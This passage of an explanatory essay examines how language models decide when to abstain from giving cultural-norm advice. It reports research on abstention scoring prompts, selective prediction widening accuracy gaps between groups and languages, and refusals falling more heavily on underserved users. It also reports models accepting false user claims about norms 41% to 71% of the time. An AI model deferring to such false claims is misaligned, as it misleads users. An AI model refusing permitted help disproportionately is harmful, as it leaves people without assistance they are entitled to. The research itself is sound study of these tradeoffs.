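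The model also has to decide how far to trust the reply. Users usually know which country they are in, but their descriptions of its norms may be wrong, and models readily accept false ones. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on statements about whom a norm applies to. When a statement attributed a norm to the wrong country in the same region, the models accepted it or gave other wrong guidance 41% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and graded the responses, but the rankings barely changed when models from two other companies did the grading. The benchmark labels hedged responses "evasive" and gives credit only for correcting the error, so training a model to score well on it could discourage honest doubt.

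### Does rewarding "I don't know" help?

A developer can also put a scoring rule in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a model maximizing its score would answer only when it was more than 70% sure. The prompt also asked for the model's confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points existed only in the prompt, and the researchers did not retrain the models.

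Zong and colleagues made each model give its best guess whenever it abstained. The guesses show how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong, which the comparison of two Claude models on cultural facts could not show. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Each cell shows the share of questions answered, then the share of those answers that were wrong.

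| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" when unsure | I-CALM prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% | 29.0%, 22.0% | 56.4%, 35.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 44.4% | 70.4%, 32.5% | 70.6%, 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.3%, 68.3% | 0.2%, 12.1% | 44.7%, 51.5% |

The prompt affects when models abstain. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. When simply told to admit uncertainty, it withheld 88% of the wrong answers and 53% of the right ones. Llama answered almost nothing under that instruction.

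I-CALM's advantage is less impressive when compared with a simple threshold on the model's stated confidence. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention over this threshold by an average of 28.7%, where quality is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Results varied widely by model, with quality rising 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini but falling 8% for GPT-5 mini. An engineer who can set a threshold outside the model may gain little from announcing a points scheme in the prompt.

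Models also don't follow the threshold rule closely. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should raise the threshold from 70% to 99.4%. GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers before the change and 47% after. When they instead offered 40 points for abstaining, answering could never score higher than abstaining, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The model seems to treat the announced points more as a hint about how cautious to be than as numbers to calculate with.

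Training models to abstain may have less effect than it seems. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent gains come largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

None of these tests used norms. A reward for abstaining can help only if the model can detect some of its errors. Most models report high confidence even when they get cultural facts wrong, so a 70% confidence threshold would not stop most of those errors.

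### A better average and a wider gap

The main objection to abstaining on low confidence is that it can widen accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. When the classifiers answered only the cases they were most confident about, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or even lost accuracy.

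When a classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised its accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. When a classifier sorted photographs by hair colour, its accuracy on the worst group fell as the confidence threshold for answering rose, because within that group it was more often wrong when it was more confident.

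This can happen when a model learns a shortcut that works for most people. One of the classifiers detected fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead and confidently miss patients who haven't been treated. "Junior employees should speak up" could be a similar shortcut, reliable in most of the offices described in a model's training data.

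The invented numbers below show the effect for 1,000 employees who ask a model about correcting a manager.

| Employees | Confident and right | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Confident and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 in the Netherlands | 600 | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| 100 in Laos | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 |

If the model answers everyone, it is right 83% of the time for Dutch employees, 45% for Lao employees and about 80% overall. If it withholds the answers it is unsure of, accuracy on the remaining answers rises to 91% overall and 95% for Dutch employees, but falls to 40% for Lao employees. This is because the model's unsure answers for Lao employees are right half the time, more often than its confident ones. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss the decline for Lao employees.

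Jones and colleagues explain this by plotting each group's answers on a line by confidence, counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. A confidence threshold removes the answers near zero and keeps the confident ones at both ends. If the answers form a symmetric bell curve centred above zero, confident right answers outnumber confident errors, so accuracy rises with the threshold. If the centre is below zero, confident errors are more common and accuracy falls. For curves of this kind, raising the threshold therefore improves accuracy only if it was above 50% before any abstention.

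Training that focuses on the group with the largest errors made accuracy more similar across groups, and a threshold then improved accuracy for every group. But this training requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to.

Later work has found related gaps in language models, mostly between languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate in an African language as low as in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. Correcting the confidence scores to match accuracy didn't raise that share, because the answers' ranking by confidence stayed the same.

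Some of this gap may arise because the questions are harder for the models in African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was equal, the difference in AUROC almost disappeared. But when questions were compared at the same level of English difficulty, most of the difference remained.

A confidence threshold chosen on English data can also let through more errors in other languages. *XDecideBench* (2026) set thresholds to keep errors near 5% in English. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, six models had error rates between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French, and higher rates in languages with little text on the web. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that when GPT-6 Luna answered the half of the cases it was most sure of in each language, it was wrong 8% of the time in English and 29% in Urdu.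 Translating the inputs reduces gaps between languages, but for norms it would remove one of the few clues to where the user lives.

### Who gets the refusals?

A developer can prevent the extra errors by setting a stricter threshold for each group that needs one, but members of those groups then get fewer answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for keeping every group's error rate within the same limit, but warns that groups with high error rates will get less service. Sometimes a group gets fewer answers even without a separate threshold. On another task in *XDecideBench*, error rates stayed near the target in most languages, but one model was confident enough to decide only 10.8% of Swahili cases, compared with 46.8% of English ones.

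If a model answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold, it is hard to keep the score informative and still answer every group equally often. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026), a study of models that match images with text, shows that groups get equal shares of answers at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group. If a model knows less about Lao norms than Dutch ones, a good score should be lower for Laos, so Lao users will get more refusals. If the score were equally high for both, Lao users would get as many answers as Dutch users, but more bad advice.

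The threshold rule also leaves some employees worse off than others. In the worked example, employees who have named their country face an average loss of 1 in the Netherlands, 2 in Thailand and 3 in Laos, even though the model makes the best available choice for each. Changing the threshold could only increase someone's average loss. Reducing the Lao employee's loss requires better information about Laos.

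*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that when a model abstains, a person has to make the decision unaided, and that this will happen most often in underrepresented groups. The harm depends on what the person can do next. Suggesting that the employee ask a trusted colleague is more useful than only refusing to answer.

Models may also abstain too little for these groups. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which models abstained less often when predicting elections in Africa and Asia. When models give cultural advice, they probably warn too little more often than too much at present.

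Clarifying questions can be spread across users more fairly than refusals can. If a model asks for a user's country only when their language or name seems unfamiliar, the burden falls on the people it already serves worst. A developer could instead ask every user once and store the answer as a setting the user can change.

### Will the user notice the warning?

A flag helps only if the user understands it as a warning. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested this with bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. They saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, with the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

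When prompted to express its certainty, GPT-4o used mostly weak expressions in Japanese (59%), as Japanese speakers often do. But participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which cancels out some of the benefit of the hedging. Hedging is so common in Japanese that readers may take it for politeness. Participants also relied on confidently worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

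The paper multiplies the rate at which users relied on confident answers by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong. This gives an estimate of how often a user would accept a confident error: 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The estimate is rough because the reliance and error rates come from different questions, and it assumes that users rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. But the study shows that a developer can't assume a translated English hedge will have the same effect.

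A general reminder that customs vary also doesn't help users tell good advice from bad, even if they take it seriously. If half of all users respond by discarding the advice, they discard good and bad advice equally. In the worked example, the average loss is then halfway between that of answering (3.55) and that of abstaining (3), or about 3.28. A caveat that users heed at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad can never produce a lower average loss than the better of those two options.

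A caveat works better if the users who need it notice it. Suppose the model tells the employee to speak up, but says that it is assuming a Dutch office. Dutch employees can ignore this, while Thai and Lao employees can reply with their country, which takes as much effort as answering a question. If 80% of them do, the average loss in the example is 2.23, compared with 2.5 for asking everyone. If only half do, it rises to about 2.73, and the model should ask first. The two options have the same average loss when about 64% of the employees outside the Netherlands notice and correct the assumption. Researchers could measure that share in several languages with an experiment like the bilingual one, using advice about office manners instead of geography questions.
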